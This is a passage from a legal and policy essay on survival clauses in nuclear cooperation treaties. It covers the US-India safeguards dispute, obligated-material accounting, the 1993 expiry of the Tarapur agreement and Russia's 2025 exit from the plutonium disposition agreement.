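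The requirement does not apply to agreements with nuclear-weapon states, but Britain and the United States gave each other the right anyway. Since both have weapons programmes, a test triggers it only if the explosive used material covered by the agreement. Under the US-Japanese agreement, any Japanese nuclear explosion would entitle the United States to demand its goods back, whereas Japan gets that right only if an American device used Japanese-supplied items or material made with them. Either government can also demand the return of its goods if the other breaks one of several core articles or materially violates its safeguards agreement.

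The US-Indian agreement lets either government demand the return of what it supplied "following the cessation of cooperation", which is broader than the statute requires. The agreement does not name a nuclear test as a trigger, but this clause would cover a test if the United States responded by ending cooperation. It could also cover a break for other reasons. The supplier has to give notice on or before the date the agreement terminates. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007) pointed out that the United States could serve this notice together with its notice ending cooperation.

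India obtained several protections in exchange. The two governments must first consult, give special weight to keeping India's reactors running, and agree on the quantity to be returned and the compensation. The supplier must then pay the fair market value of the goods and their removal costs before anything leaves India, whereas under the 2018 US-British agreement reimbursement comes after removal. India could not lawfully refuse all terms, but a genuine disagreement over the price might delay a return for a long time.

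The survival clauses also differ on whether the right to reclaim material outlasts the agreement. The US-Japanese clause preserves that right, so if Japan tested a weapon ten years after the agreement ended, the United States could still demand the return of its material. The right is not preserved in the US-Indian and US-British clauses. If India tested a weapon ten years after termination and the United States had not already given notice, India would still be bound by its pledge not to use American material in the device, but the United States could not reclaim the material under the agreement.

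No supplier is publicly known to have used such a right to take back its nuclear goods. When the 1963 US-Indian agreement expired, the American-supplied fuel stayed in India. A supplier has good reason to hesitate because it would have to ship highly radioactive fuel across the world, find somewhere to store it, and pay for it. The right is probably more useful as a threat while the customer still needs its reactors and wants more fuel.

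### Did India promise safeguards forever?

A survival clause can list the right articles and still lead to a serious dispute if one of them is ambiguous. This happened with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no general duty to open its civil reactors to inspectors. In July 2005, President George W. Bush offered to seek an exemption from the rules that barred nuclear trade with India. India agreed to put more of its civil programme under IAEA safeguards, including eight power reactors of its own that inspectors had never covered. In return, it wanted a lifetime supply of fuel, but American law required safeguards to continue even if the fuel stopped, for instance because India tested another nuclear weapon.

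The negotiators put both positions into Article 5.6 of the US-Indian agreement. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to gather friendly supplier countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India promised safeguards "in perpetuity". But the same paragraph says that India's agreement with the IAEA will provide for "corrective measures", which it does not define, to keep India's reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. The preamble to the IAEA agreement repeats the phrase and calls uninterrupted access to fuel an "essential basis" for India's acceptance of safeguards.

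The IAEA's board approved that agreement on 1 August 2008. Rust, a retired US arms control official, argued two weeks later that the wording could let India demand the removal of safeguards from parts of its civil programme after a fuel cut-off. He thought it could also let India delay safeguards on its own reactors until it was satisfied with the fuel assurances.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had not settled the point. As Rust recounts, he told the board that the agreement met the agency's legal requirements, was of indefinite duration, and followed established practice on when safeguards end, which supported the American view. But he also called the preamble an integral part of the agreement and mentioned the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes release a state from a treaty. Rust took these remarks as support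 for India.

The US government maintained that the agreement met American requirements. A statute published by GovInfo had made it US policy to ensure that India's safeguards could reliably cover any nuclear exports. India stressed the link to fuel. Rust complained that neither government would say exactly what it thought "corrective measures" allowed, because a clear answer would help its critics at home. The Bush administration asked Congress not to release its unclassified answers to more than 40 questions about the deal.

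For American goods, the US reading is stronger. Article 10.1 repeats the statutory guaranty almost word for word, with no condition about fuel. A preamble can help interpret a treaty's articles but does not usually override them. The doctrine ElBaradei mentioned also fits poorly. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and here they had foreseen a fuel cut-off and written about what to do.

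India's case is better for the reactors it built itself. Its promise to safeguard them appears in Article 5.6(c), next to the corrective measures, and is made expressly in light of the fuel assurances. But the survival clause preserves only paragraph (c). After termination, the American fuel commitments in paragraphs (a) and (b) would lapse, while India's promise and its right to take undefined corrective measures would continue. India could then argue that the United States had kept the benefit of India's promise but dropped the fuel commitments it gave in return.

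Some Indian critics had the opposite worry. In *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, Chellaney (2010) objected that the United States could suspend its consent to reprocessing while India's obligations remained "in perpetuity". If a suspension lasted more than six months, India would be entitled to consultations about compensation, but not to compensation.

Rust wanted the governments to clarify the point before approving the deal. Congress approved it within two months anyway, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and the agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008. No fuel cut-off has since forced the governments to say which reading is right.

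### Cancelling a clause by agreement

The parties to a treaty can generally cancel a survival clause if they all agree. Under the Vienna Convention, they can end a treaty at any time by consent (Article 54) or amend it (Article 39), and no special rule exempts survival clauses. The US-British and Australian-Russian clauses confirm this by allowing the governments to agree otherwise in writing. The US-Indian clause has no such general release, but the two governments could amend it.

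The governments of India and Canada tried to make it harder to release items from their agreement. They can jointly decide that items are no longer subject to it, but the decision takes effect only if they also withdraw those items from the recipient's jurisdiction. This restriction could stop officials from casually waiving the rules for fuel that stays in India, although the two governments could still amend the paragraph that contains it.

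Other obstacles come from outside the agreement. The United States and India cannot cancel India's separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. An American president who wanted to give up the safeguards guaranty would presumably need an exemption from Section 123a and a vote of Congress. A neighbour of India that feared the release of plutonium could protest, but would have no right under the bilateral treaty unless the parties had meant to give it one.

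Cancellation is more controversial when a clause protects private investors. The Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy trade and investment signed in 1994, allows foreign investors to bring arbitration claims against states. Article 47(3), known as a sunset clause, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. It is meant to reassure a company that a government will not remove the treaty's protection as soon as the company has paid for a power station.

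Italy left the treaty on 1 January 2016, then refused a production concession to Rockhopper, a British oil company that wanted to develop a field in the Adriatic. Rockhopper relied on the sunset clause to sue in 2017, and in 2022 the arbitrators awarded it about 190 million euros plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty.

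EU governments have tried to cancel such clauses among themselves. Twenty-three of them signed a treaty in 2020 that ended their bilateral investment treaties with one another and expressly terminated the sunset clauses, including those of treaties that had already ended.

The Energy Charter Treaty was harder to deal with because it also had parties outside the EU. In the *Komstroy* judgment of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration article did not apply to a dispute between an EU state and an investor from another EU state. In June 2024, the EU and 26 of its 27 members declared that the article had never applied to such disputes, so the sunset clause could not extend it to them. They also prepared an agreement among themselves to the same effect.

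The governments' best argument is that they made the treaty and can decide what it means between them. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows some parties to modify a multilateral treaty among themselves if they do not affect the rights of the others or undermine the treaty's purpose. An investor can answer that 20 years of protection is worthless if its own government and the host government can cancel it when a claim arrives. Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty gives this answer some support, because it prevents the parties from using another agreement between them to reduce the treaty's investment protections where the treaty is more favourable to the investor.

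Most arbitral tribunals have sided with investors on whether the treaty covers disputes inside the EU. The tribunal in *Vattenfall v. Germany* did so in 2018, relying partly on Article 16. The tribunal in *Green Power v. Spain* disagreed in 2022, but it had its legal seat in Stockholm and therefore gave EU law more weight. National courts are also divided. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that investors could not bring such arbitrations against EU states. In the same year, Australia's High Court allowed investors to have an award against Spain recognised, and in 2024 a US appeals court held that American courts had jurisdiction over similar requests. None of these rulings addressed whether states can cancel a sunset clause, but the governments' 2024 declaration depends on the same argument about arbitration inside the EU.

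The timing of the cancellation probably matters most. States have a strong argument for ending protection for investments that nobody has made yet. Their argument is weakest once an investor has accepted the offer of arbitration and filed a claim, because the convention that governs many of these disputes forbids a party to withdraw its consent unilaterally. Between these points, the law is unsettled, and the answer depends partly on whether the investor holds its own right or only benefits from a promise between states.

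This is less of a problem for a nuclear survival clause, because the supplier government holds the rights and can waive them. In the eight-member joint lab, however, five members could release one another from a promise not to use the model for military purposes, but they would still owe it to the other three.

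## How obligations follow nuclear material, and when they end

Most survival clauses last as long as covered material remains in the country, so officials applying one have to know which material it covers. B has probably bought fuel from several suppliers, and uranium from different mines mixes when plants convert and enrich it. After that, nobody can tell which atoms came from A. Governments therefore attach their conditions to quantities of material recorded in an account.

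### Labels, shares and swaps

Obligated material is nuclear material that carries conditions owed to a supplier state. The operator of a plant or reactor records it under a code for that supplier. Under the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024), British operators must report changes in their stocks separately for each obligation.

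The same kilogram can carry conditions from two suppliers. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that the United States and Canada attach their own conditions to material they upgrade. Anyone holding Australian uranium from an American enrichment plant therefore has to satisfy both governments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined codes for such cases, including one for Australia and Euratom. If Australia's conditions lapsed, the other supplier's would still apply.

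Accountants use two rules when obligated material mixes with other material. Under the equivalence rule, they designate an equal quantity of the mixture as obligated, because atoms of the same isotope are interchangeable. They cannot designate material of lower quality instead, such as natural uranium in place of enriched uranium. Under the proportionality rule, if 30 percent of what enters a process is obligated, then 30 percent of what comes out is obligated too. The Australian Parliament's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, which credits depositors with the right amount but does not keep their particular notes and coins.

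Because an obligation attaches to a quantity of material, two sites can also exchange obligations in their books without moving anything. For example, a site with obligated uranium can make an exchange with a site that has unobligated uranium. The US Department of Energy requires the two lots to match in quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, counted 817 such exchanges in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015 (*Nuclear Material*, 2016). Commercial facilities made 802 of them, mainly to meet customers' demand and to avoid the cost and risk of transport.

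The United States uses low-enriched uranium to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen required for its nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy's position is that this uranium must be unobligated. By 2015, most low-enriched uranium in the country carried foreign obligations. The last plant that made unobligated uranium had stopped enriching in 2013. The remaining plant, in New Mexico, uses foreign technology, so its product is obligated even if the uranium it starts with is not.

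Some critics in Australia object that, under equivalence, Australian atoms may end up in a military programme. DFAT replies that tracking individual atoms is impossible, and that Australian uranium in a shared process adds nothing to the quantity or quality of the material a state withdraws for military use. This is a good answer about the mixture, but it does not address the possibility that imports free a country's own uranium for weapons, which no obligation code would reveal.

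### Plutonium made from supplied fuel

A supplier that controlled only the uranium it shipped would lose control of the plutonium that forms in that uranium. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), usually called INFCIRC/66, deals with this for agreements that place only particular items under safeguards. It covers material "produced in or by the use of safeguarded nuclear material", as well as material produced, processed or used in a safeguarded reactor or other main facility. If A had supplied the reactor on those terms, plutonium made there from someone else's uranium would also fall under safeguards.

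The obligation can continue through further rounds of production. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) includes "subsequent generations" of plutonium and similar material in the inventory. If India made new fuel from covered plutonium and that fuel bred more plutonium, the new plutonium would be covered too. The founders of a joint AI lab would have to decide whether to apply a similar rule to derivative models.

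Suppose that 80 percent of the fuel in B's reactor is obligated to A and 20 percent to another supplier, C. The spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. By proportionality, 160 kilograms are obligated to A and 40 to C. Both suppliers consent to reprocessing, and B separates the plutonium and stores it as a single mixed stock. Assume that nothing is lost in processing.

A's agreement then ends, but its survival clause keeps the balances unchanged. Next, the operator swaps A's obligations on 100 kilograms with a second site in B, which has 100 kilograms of matching unobligated plutonium. Finally, the first site burns 60 kilograms from its mixed stock. In this example, all 60 kilograms are used up and no new plutonium forms.

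| Step | First site, owed to A | First site, owed to C | First site, unobligated | Second site, owed to A | Second site, unobligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B separates the plutonium | 160 kg | 40 kg | 0 | 0 | 100 kg |
| A's agreement ends, with a survival clause | 160 kg | 40 kg | 0 | 0 | 100 kg |
| The sites swap obligations on 100 kg | 60 kg | 40 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 0 |
| The first site burns 60 kg | 42 kg | 28 kg | 70 kg | 100 kg | 0 |

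The swap moves A's obligations without reducing them, because B still holds 160 kilograms obligated to A. The burn then reduces the obligations to both A and C. Just before it, 30 percent of the first site's stock was obligated to A, so burning 60 kilograms there lowers A's balance by 18 kilograms. C's balance falls by 12 kilograms. B ends up with 142 kilograms obligated to A and 28 to C.

These final figures depend on how the operator attributes the burned plutonium. Dividing it in proportion is a natural extension of the rule for mixtures. But if the operator had kept A's 60 kilograms in separate containers and burned only those, B would owe A duties on just 100 kilograms. A supplier that cares about the difference should settle the method in the agreement or its accounting arrangements.

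If A's agreement had no survival clause and the narrow reading of Article 70 were correct, A's balance would drop from 160 kilograms to zero on the day the agreement ended. This would not affect C's balance, which would still fall from 40 kilograms to 28 after the burn. IAEA safeguards might continue on all the plutonium, depending on B's other treaties.

INFCIRC/66 divides produced plutonium differently from how the suppliers do. If the reactor is under safeguards only because of its fuel, the amount covered depends on the safeguarded fuel's share of the fissionable isotopes in the core. At 30 percent or more, all the plutonium produced comes under safeguards; below that, only the matching fraction does. If A's fuel were the only safeguarded fuel in the core, its 80 percent share would put all 200 kilograms under safeguards, although A's own conditions would cover only 160. If C's were the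 only safeguarded fuel, IAEA safeguards would cover only 40 kilograms.

### The ways out of safeguards

Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards on nuclear material end if the IAEA determines that the material has been "consumed", has been diluted until it is "no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant" to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The standard safeguards agreement for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons uses the same three tests.

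The tests for ending obligations are strict. A reactor consumes the atoms it splits, but the obligations still cover the uranium and plutonium left in spent fuel. Blending weapons-grade uranium down to reactor fuel makes it much less dangerous but does not dilute it enough to end the obligations, because a reactor can still use it. Material counts as irrecoverable if recovering it is impractical. Traces of plutonium scattered through solid waste might qualify, but a reprocessing plant could recover the plutonium in B's storage pond. If B left the fuel there, its duties could continue for generations.

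The standard agreement also covers residues that a state does not currently consider worth processing. The state and the IAEA must consult on suitable measures for them, and safeguards do not end just because recovery would be inconvenient.

INFCIRC/66 bars B from sending safeguarded material abroad until the IAEA is satisfied that an approved condition applies, such as adequate safeguards in the receiving state. If the material later comes back, it returns to B's account. A's own conditions also stop binding B after an approved transfer, so A has to use its power of consent to make sure the new holder accepts similar ones.

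Safeguards can also end when a state returns material to the original supplier, with a qualification that stops the state from passing material through the supplier just to remove safeguards. If B has improved the uranium, for instance by enriching it, safeguards continue after the return unless the plutonium or other special material produced in it has been separated out or released from safeguards.

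Substitution lets a state take material out of safeguards by placing other material under them instead. Under INFCIRC/66, the replacement must be the same element and must not already be under safeguards. It must contain at least as much fissionable material, allowing for processing losses, at a similar or higher concentration. The IAEA may also accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent. The 1994 IAEA agreement gives India a right to substitute equivalent quantities of the same type of material after notifying the agency.

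Substitution is useful mainly to states that have unsafeguarded material to offer, and a state whose entire nuclear programme is under safeguards has none. Substitution maintains the quantity of material under safeguards but does not protect the supplier's interest in a particular batch. A supplier that wants a say over that batch has to keep its own right of consent.

Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards can also end when the conditions in the safeguards agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise". A fixed-term agreement could therefore release plutonium that was still usable. Of the ways safeguards can end, this one matters most when a treaty is ending. The 1973 formula behind the suppliers' guidelines closes this gap by tying an agreement's duration to the material. India's 1994 agreement does the same, lasting until safeguards have ended on every listed item, unless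 India and the IAEA agree to end it sooner.

The IAEA's decision to end safeguards does not always end B's obligations to A. Under cooperation agreements of the kind the UK government describes, a substitution that satisfied the IAEA would not automatically release B from A's conditions.

### Can suppliers find their material?

The accounting rules are precise, but a supplier can apply them only if it receives the figures. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the public summary of a classified report, assessed how well the United States could do so. Between September 2010 and June 2011, auditors reviewed all 27 US cooperation agreements, examined the national database of nuclear material, interviewed officials and visited four countries that held American-obligated material. They chose countries partly by how much material had been sent there, so the interviews do not represent every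 partner.

The auditors concluded that the United States could not fully account for its material overseas. The database recorded exports well but did not reliably track what happened to the material afterwards. Most agreements entitled the United States to inventory information on request, but officials had not asked for it systematically. U.S. officials compared balances every year with only five partners and received figures for individual facilities from only one. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then covered 27 countries, was one page. Australia compared balances annually with all its partners.

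The European Commission (2025) has issued new Euratom safeguards rules that apply from 6 July 2025. It has a treaty duty to ensure compliance with the conditions Euratom accepts from outside suppliers, but an American official cannot use a one-page total to check how well it does so. In 1995, US officials estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of American-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would be unable to identify which European countries or facilities held such material.

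In 1992, Congress gave officials 90 days to report where American exports of highly enriched uranium were. According to the audit, by January 1993 they had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500 remaining abroad. The other 16,340 kilograms were not necessarily missing. American estimates matched partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in 8 cases the partner did not reply in time. More seriously, nobody finished the work over the next 18 years.

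The auditors also looked at the duty to guard the material. American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010. The sites met international security guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other 7 were unknown. After 13 of the 21 poor results, the teams took at least five years to return. None of the agreements specifically gave American officials the right to enter a site and check its security.

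The Department of Energy, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally disagreed with the recommendations. They considered annual comparisons with every partner impractical and unwarranted, and pointed out that the IAEA already inspected the material. They also feared that partners would demand equal access to American facilities. The State Department said that partners had admitted American teams to every site the teams had asked to visit.

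The agencies' argument about the IAEA is strongest on diversion to weapons, since inspectors look for diversion regardless of who supplied the material. It is weak on rights owed only to the United States, because the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply and keeps countries' inventories confidential. Its inspectors could confirm that all the plutonium at a site was present without knowing whether the United States had a veto over reprocessing or exporting it.

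The agencies had some reason to fear reciprocity. GAO accepted that the concern deserved careful thought, and Energy Department officials noted that facility-level accounting with Australia would require reports on hundreds of American sites. But this concern does not explain why the agencies had not asked more partners for the inventory information they had already promised.

American accounting improved unevenly after the audit. The Department of Energy completed a first inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reported that more than 13,000 kilograms remained overseas. American teams had not visited 11 important sites, which together held more than 3,500 kilograms, in over 20 years. Some countries had also refused access to sites, which weakens the State Department's earlier argument that formal access rights were unnecessary.

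Plutonium took longer, and in June 2017 the Department of Energy told the auditors that it had begun to reconcile its records of American plutonium overseas and that this would take years. According to GAO, the agencies had not introduced facility-by-facility reporting or a central database by September 2016. The State Department had not sought access rights in new agreements because it did not think partners would accept them.

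The United States has also had trouble tracking material that it holds on other countries' terms. The GAO audit of label swaps found that the tracking procedures were generally reliable but that some facilities had carried negative balances for long periods, meaning they had traded away more of a material than they physically had. In some circumstances, this could put the United States in breach of its agreements. By June 2019, officials had created a report to monitor each facility's balances and were writing a handbook on the rules, according to a GAO follow-up.

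## Two agreements that ended: Tarapur in 1993 and US-Russian plutonium disposal in 2025

India and the United States had almost the same dispute as A and B. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply two reactors and their fuel for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. The 30-year agreement had no survival clause. When it expired in October 1993, more than 20 years' worth of spent fuel was still in India.

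In 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from its own weapons programme. Their agreement did have a survival clause, but its wording did not fit the way Russia left in 2025.

### What India promised in 1963

The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reproduces the 1963 agreement and a later agreement on inspections. Article X of the 1963 agreement keeps it in force for 30 years. In Article VII, India guarantees that the safeguards in Article VI "shall be maintained" and that no one will use anything transferred under the agreement for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for any other military purpose. Neither guarantee has its own end date, whereas the promise in Article II to buy and sell fuel applies only "during the period of this Agreement".

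Article II also restricts reprocessing. India could reprocess Tarapur's fuel in its own plants only if both governments determined that safeguards would work there.

The negotiators expected the IAEA to take over the inspections. If the governments could not agree on terms for this, either could terminate the agreement early, and India would then have to return the American nuclear material on request, at American prices. But the negotiators wrote nothing about fuel left in India when the agreement's 30 years ran out.

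The IAEA took over inspections in January 1971, under an agreement with both governments. Section 4 of that agreement suspended the American right to inspect items for as long as the agreement covered them. Section 27 kept it in force only "during the term" of the 1963 agreement, so the IAEA's authority would expire when the 1963 agreement did.

An annex listed what the United States had delivered so far: the two reactors, built by General Electric, and 598 fuel elements containing 82,886 kilograms of uranium. About 1,864.5 kilograms of this was uranium-235, an average enrichment of roughly 2.2 percent. The annex also listed 68 detector assemblies containing four grams of uranium enriched to 93 percent.

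The worry was the plutonium that would form in the fuel. Milhollin, an American law professor, estimated in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987) that Tarapur's spent fuel would contain about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium by 1993, enough for 225 bombs at eight kilograms each. Most of it would be of a grade that can lower a weapon's yield, but he thought India could extract some 180 kilograms of weapons-grade or nearly weapons-grade plutonium by reprocessing the lightly irradiated fuel separately.

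### From the 1974 test to the last French fuel

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS rather than Tarapur. CIRUS was a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The US Congress responded in 1978 with a law that, after a grace period, banned exports of reactor fuel to any state without nuclear weapons unless it accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites. India refused. In 1980, a US Senate hearing considered two pending applications to send Tarapur about 38 more tons of fuel.

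India warned that a cut-off would breach the 1963 agreement and free India from safeguards and the peaceful-use pledge. This was a serious legal argument, because a material breach by one party can entitle the other to terminate. Milhollin thought India was probably bluffing, since any other supplier would have imposed stricter controls.

The governments avoided a confrontation by bringing in France. In November 1982, the United States and India gave up their rights to supply and receive the fuel, and France agreed to complete the deliveries "within the framework" of the 1963 agreement, which otherwise stayed the same. During the talks, according to Milhollin, France tried to get India to accept safeguards with no time limit on the French fuel. India resisted, and the negotiators left the question open, so the governments knew about the gap 11 years before the agreement ended.

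After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, France too asked India to allow inspections at all its sites. India again refused, and France decided not to supply fuel after October 1993, as Business India (1993) reported.

### Did the fuel become free?

India held that every American right would end with the agreement. A 1993 press report, reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, quotes a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission saying that expiry "automatically lifts Tarapur from international safeguards" and leaves India free to reprocess the fuel. Milhollin had described the same position six years earlier. The US State Department replied that the safeguards and peaceful-use obligations had no time limit, both because permanence was inherent in peaceful nuclear cooperation and because the agreement required it.

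The plain wording of Article X supported India's position, which matches the narrow reading of Article 70. India also owned the fuel outright under Article II.

Milhollin made the best case for the United States. He argued that if India was right, fuel delivered in the 1960s would carry safeguards for almost 30 years, but fuel delivered in 1987 would spend about three years in a reactor, cool in a pond for another year, and be available for weapons in 1993. In his view, the United States could not have intended to worry less about bombs as deliveries continued, and India could not have believed that it did. He concluded that the 30-year term limited only the commitment to supply fuel and matched the reactors' expected life.

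The record of the negotiations gives this some support. James Ramey, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the U.S. Congress in September 1963 that the fuel sales would cover 25 years. Adding time for construction brings that close to 30 years. But Article X applies to "this Agreement", not just to the fuel sales, and negotiators who wanted the guarantees to last longer could easily have said so.

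If Milhollin's interpretation is correct, the United States did not need the broad reading of Article 70, because the default rule does not apply when a treaty provides otherwise. If it is wrong, the American claim depends on showing that India's duties arose from the deliveries and not just from the text.

The no-weapons pledge does well on this test because it concerns the things transferred and has no time limit of its own. India could object, as Russia could under its agreement with Australia, that nobody had transferred the plutonium. Article VII gives this objection some force, because the matching American pledge expressly mentions material "produced at the Tarapur Atomic Power Station" and India's does not. The better interpretation, though, is that making plutonium for bombs from American uranium in an American reactor is a military use of both, since the pledge would otherwise have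 covered mainly uranium that was useless for weapons. India had also promised in 1974 to use Tarapur's plutonium only for the station's own needs.

The American claim to inspections was weaker. Even if India's guarantee of safeguards survived, the IAEA's mandate expressly ended with the term of the 1963 agreement. The United States could argue that its own suspended right to inspect then revived, but it would have had to send inspectors to a country that denied they had any right to be there.

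The two governments had disagreed about reprocessing long before 1993. India argued that it no longer needed American agreement to reprocess, because the IAEA had taken over the American safeguards rights in 1971 and agreed in 1980 to inspect an Indian reprocessing plant. But the 1971 agreement gave the IAEA only the American rights in two paragraphs of Article VI. The requirement for a joint determination is in Article II, and section 4 of the 1971 agreement left the two governments' other rights and duties towards each other unchanged.

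In June 1993, as the deadline approached, a US embassy official said that Washington would react "very sharply" if India reprocessed American fuel, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). M. R. Srinivasan, who had helped negotiate the 1963 agreement for India, replied that the Americans had specifically allowed reprocessing and had been backtracking ever since.

| India's duty | Narrow reading of Article 70 | Broad reading of Article 70 | New agreement of March 1994 |
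|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fuel and its plutonium out of weapons | Ends in October 1993 | Continues | New pledge to the IAEA |
| Admit inspectors | Ends | Doubtful, and the IAEA's mandate ends in any case | New duty until safeguards end on every item |
| Obtain American agreement to reprocessing | Ends | Arguably continues | No American role |
| Obtain American agreement to exports of the material | Ends | Arguably continues | IAEA must first arrange safeguards |

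### How India and the IAEA settled it

India never carried out its threat to end the inspections. It exchanged letters with the IAEA on 1 October 1993, about three weeks before the expiry, and again on 1 December. A full agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/433, followed on 1 March 1994. It treats both exchanges of letters as agreements under which nuclear material was already subject to safeguards. The letters therefore seem to have given the inspectors a legal basis to keep working during the four months after the 1963 agreement expired.

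The new agreement covers all the nuclear material that the old safeguards had covered, and it has no fixed term.

In some ways India promised more in 1994 than in 1963. The 1963 pledge ruled out atomic weapons and military uses, which left room to argue that a "peaceful" explosion was allowed. The 1994 pledge rules out "any nuclear explosive device". India also accepted binding arbitration at the IAEA's request, whereas the 1963 agreement had no procedure for settling disputes.

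The United States is not a party to the 1994 agreement and has no say under it over reprocessing or exports. The 1971 annex listed the reactors as American items in their own right, but the 1994 annex covers a facility only while it contains, uses or processes covered material. India had stated a similar position in the 1963 agreement, where it said that it accepted controls on the reactors only because they would follow from the controls on the fuel.

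India probably accepted the new terms because it still needed help. Milhollin had predicted that the United States would have little leverage by 1993, when the reactors would be near the end of their lives. But the station's managers wanted to run them until 2010 on fuel containing recovered plutonium, and France had stopped deliveries. According to India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*, the IAEA cleared the plutonium fuel plan shortly before the new agreement.

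In July 2010, following their 2008 nuclear agreement, India and the United States signed an arrangement on reprocessing. It gives American consent only for reprocessing at two new plants that India would build and the IAEA would inspect. As Chellaney complained, the American spent fuel at Tarapur would have to wait until at least one of them existed. India had thus accepted American terms for reprocessing this fuel 17 years after claiming to be free of them.

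This history does not settle which reading of Article 70 is correct. Section 27 had ended the IAEA's mandate, so inspectors needed a new one even if the old duties had survived. The need for a new agreement therefore doesn't support the narrow reading. Nor is the broad reading established by the fact that the material stayed under safeguards without an obvious break, since India agreed to this in a new treaty with a different partner and did not concede that it had been bound all along. The United States could not have obtained a ruling from the ICJ unless India had consented to the case.

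### The plutonium agreement and its survival clause

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia each had more plutonium than they needed. In the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, each promised to make at least 34 tonnes of its own plutonium permanently hard to use for military purposes. That is 4,250 times eight kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. The agreement did not involve any supply of nuclear material.

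According to the State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), each country would make the plutonium into reactor fuel and irradiate at least 1.3 tonnes of it a year. The spent fuel had to deliver a radiation dose of at least one sievert an hour at a distance of one metre, even 30 years later. Anyone who stood beside it would receive a potentially fatal dose within hours, which would make the fuel very hard to steal. The countries could use another disposal method only if both governments agreed to it in writing.

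Under Article XIII, the agreement ends when the two governments confirm that each has disposed of its 34 tonnes, or earlier if they agree in writing. It does not provide for one side to leave.

The survival clause, in the same article, is unusually thorough. After termination, neither country may use the covered plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose, and neither may export it without the other's agreement. Each must continue to account for the spent fuel and guard it. The duty to protect confidential information also survives, which it does not under the US-British agreement of 2018. If the governments fail to agree on later monitoring, each must let the other's inspectors examine the spent fuel when the other has a concern about its location or condition. Reprocessing is forbidden unless the two countries have agreed on how to monitor it.

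This clause has two limits. It applies only to termination "in accordance with paragraph 3 or 4", which means completion of the work or an agreement in writing, so it does not cover a unilateral exit. The main pledge also covers plutonium only "once it is received at any disposition facility". The amended text defines these facilities as fuel fabrication plants, reactors, and stores for the material that those plants receive or for the resulting spent fuel. Plutonium still in its original store would not be covered.

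Under the original text of 2000, reproduced in IPFM's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, the pledge began earlier. It applied as soon as plutonium reached a plant that converted weapon components into oxide. The 2010 changes moved the starting point to the next stage. (IPFM is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.)

An earlier US-Russian text on plutonium production, also posted by IPFM, avoids the first limit. It lets either government terminate on a year's notice but keeps the obligations on the plutonium in effect after termination "for any reason". The drafters of the 2000 agreement may have seen no need for these words because they gave neither side a right to leave.

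### Russia's suspension and denunciation

The US fuel plant in South Carolina was late and expensive. The Obama administration decided to abandon it, dilute the plutonium with other material and bury the mixture. This was probably cheaper, but it needed Russia's written agreement, and Washington went ahead with its plans before getting it.

President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement by decree on 3 October 2016. IPFM's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation on the suspension* (2016) gives an English translation. Putin cited unfriendly American actions, a "radical change of circumstances" and the inability of the United States to meet its own obligations. The suspension would take effect 120 days after the United States received notice.

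Point 3 of the decree probably orders that the plutonium covered by the agreement not be used for nuclear weapons, related research or any other military purpose. In the translation, the material "is not being used" for these purposes, which sounds like a description of the facts in 2016. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) translates the same words as "shall not be used". The Russian original, the Kremlin's *О приостановлении Российской Федерацией действия Соглашения*, is in the present tense, which Russian legal drafters often use for commands. The sentence is also one of the decree's operative points and begins with the verb "to establish".

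Later that month, parliament passed a law on the suspension that did not repeat point 3. Nine years later it voted to end the agreement, and Putin signed the law on 27 October 2025. In the translation in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the law has a single operative sentence, which denounces (gives formal notice of leaving) the agreement and its two protocols. It does not mention the 2016 decree or any continuing duty.

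### Does a treaty pledge remain?

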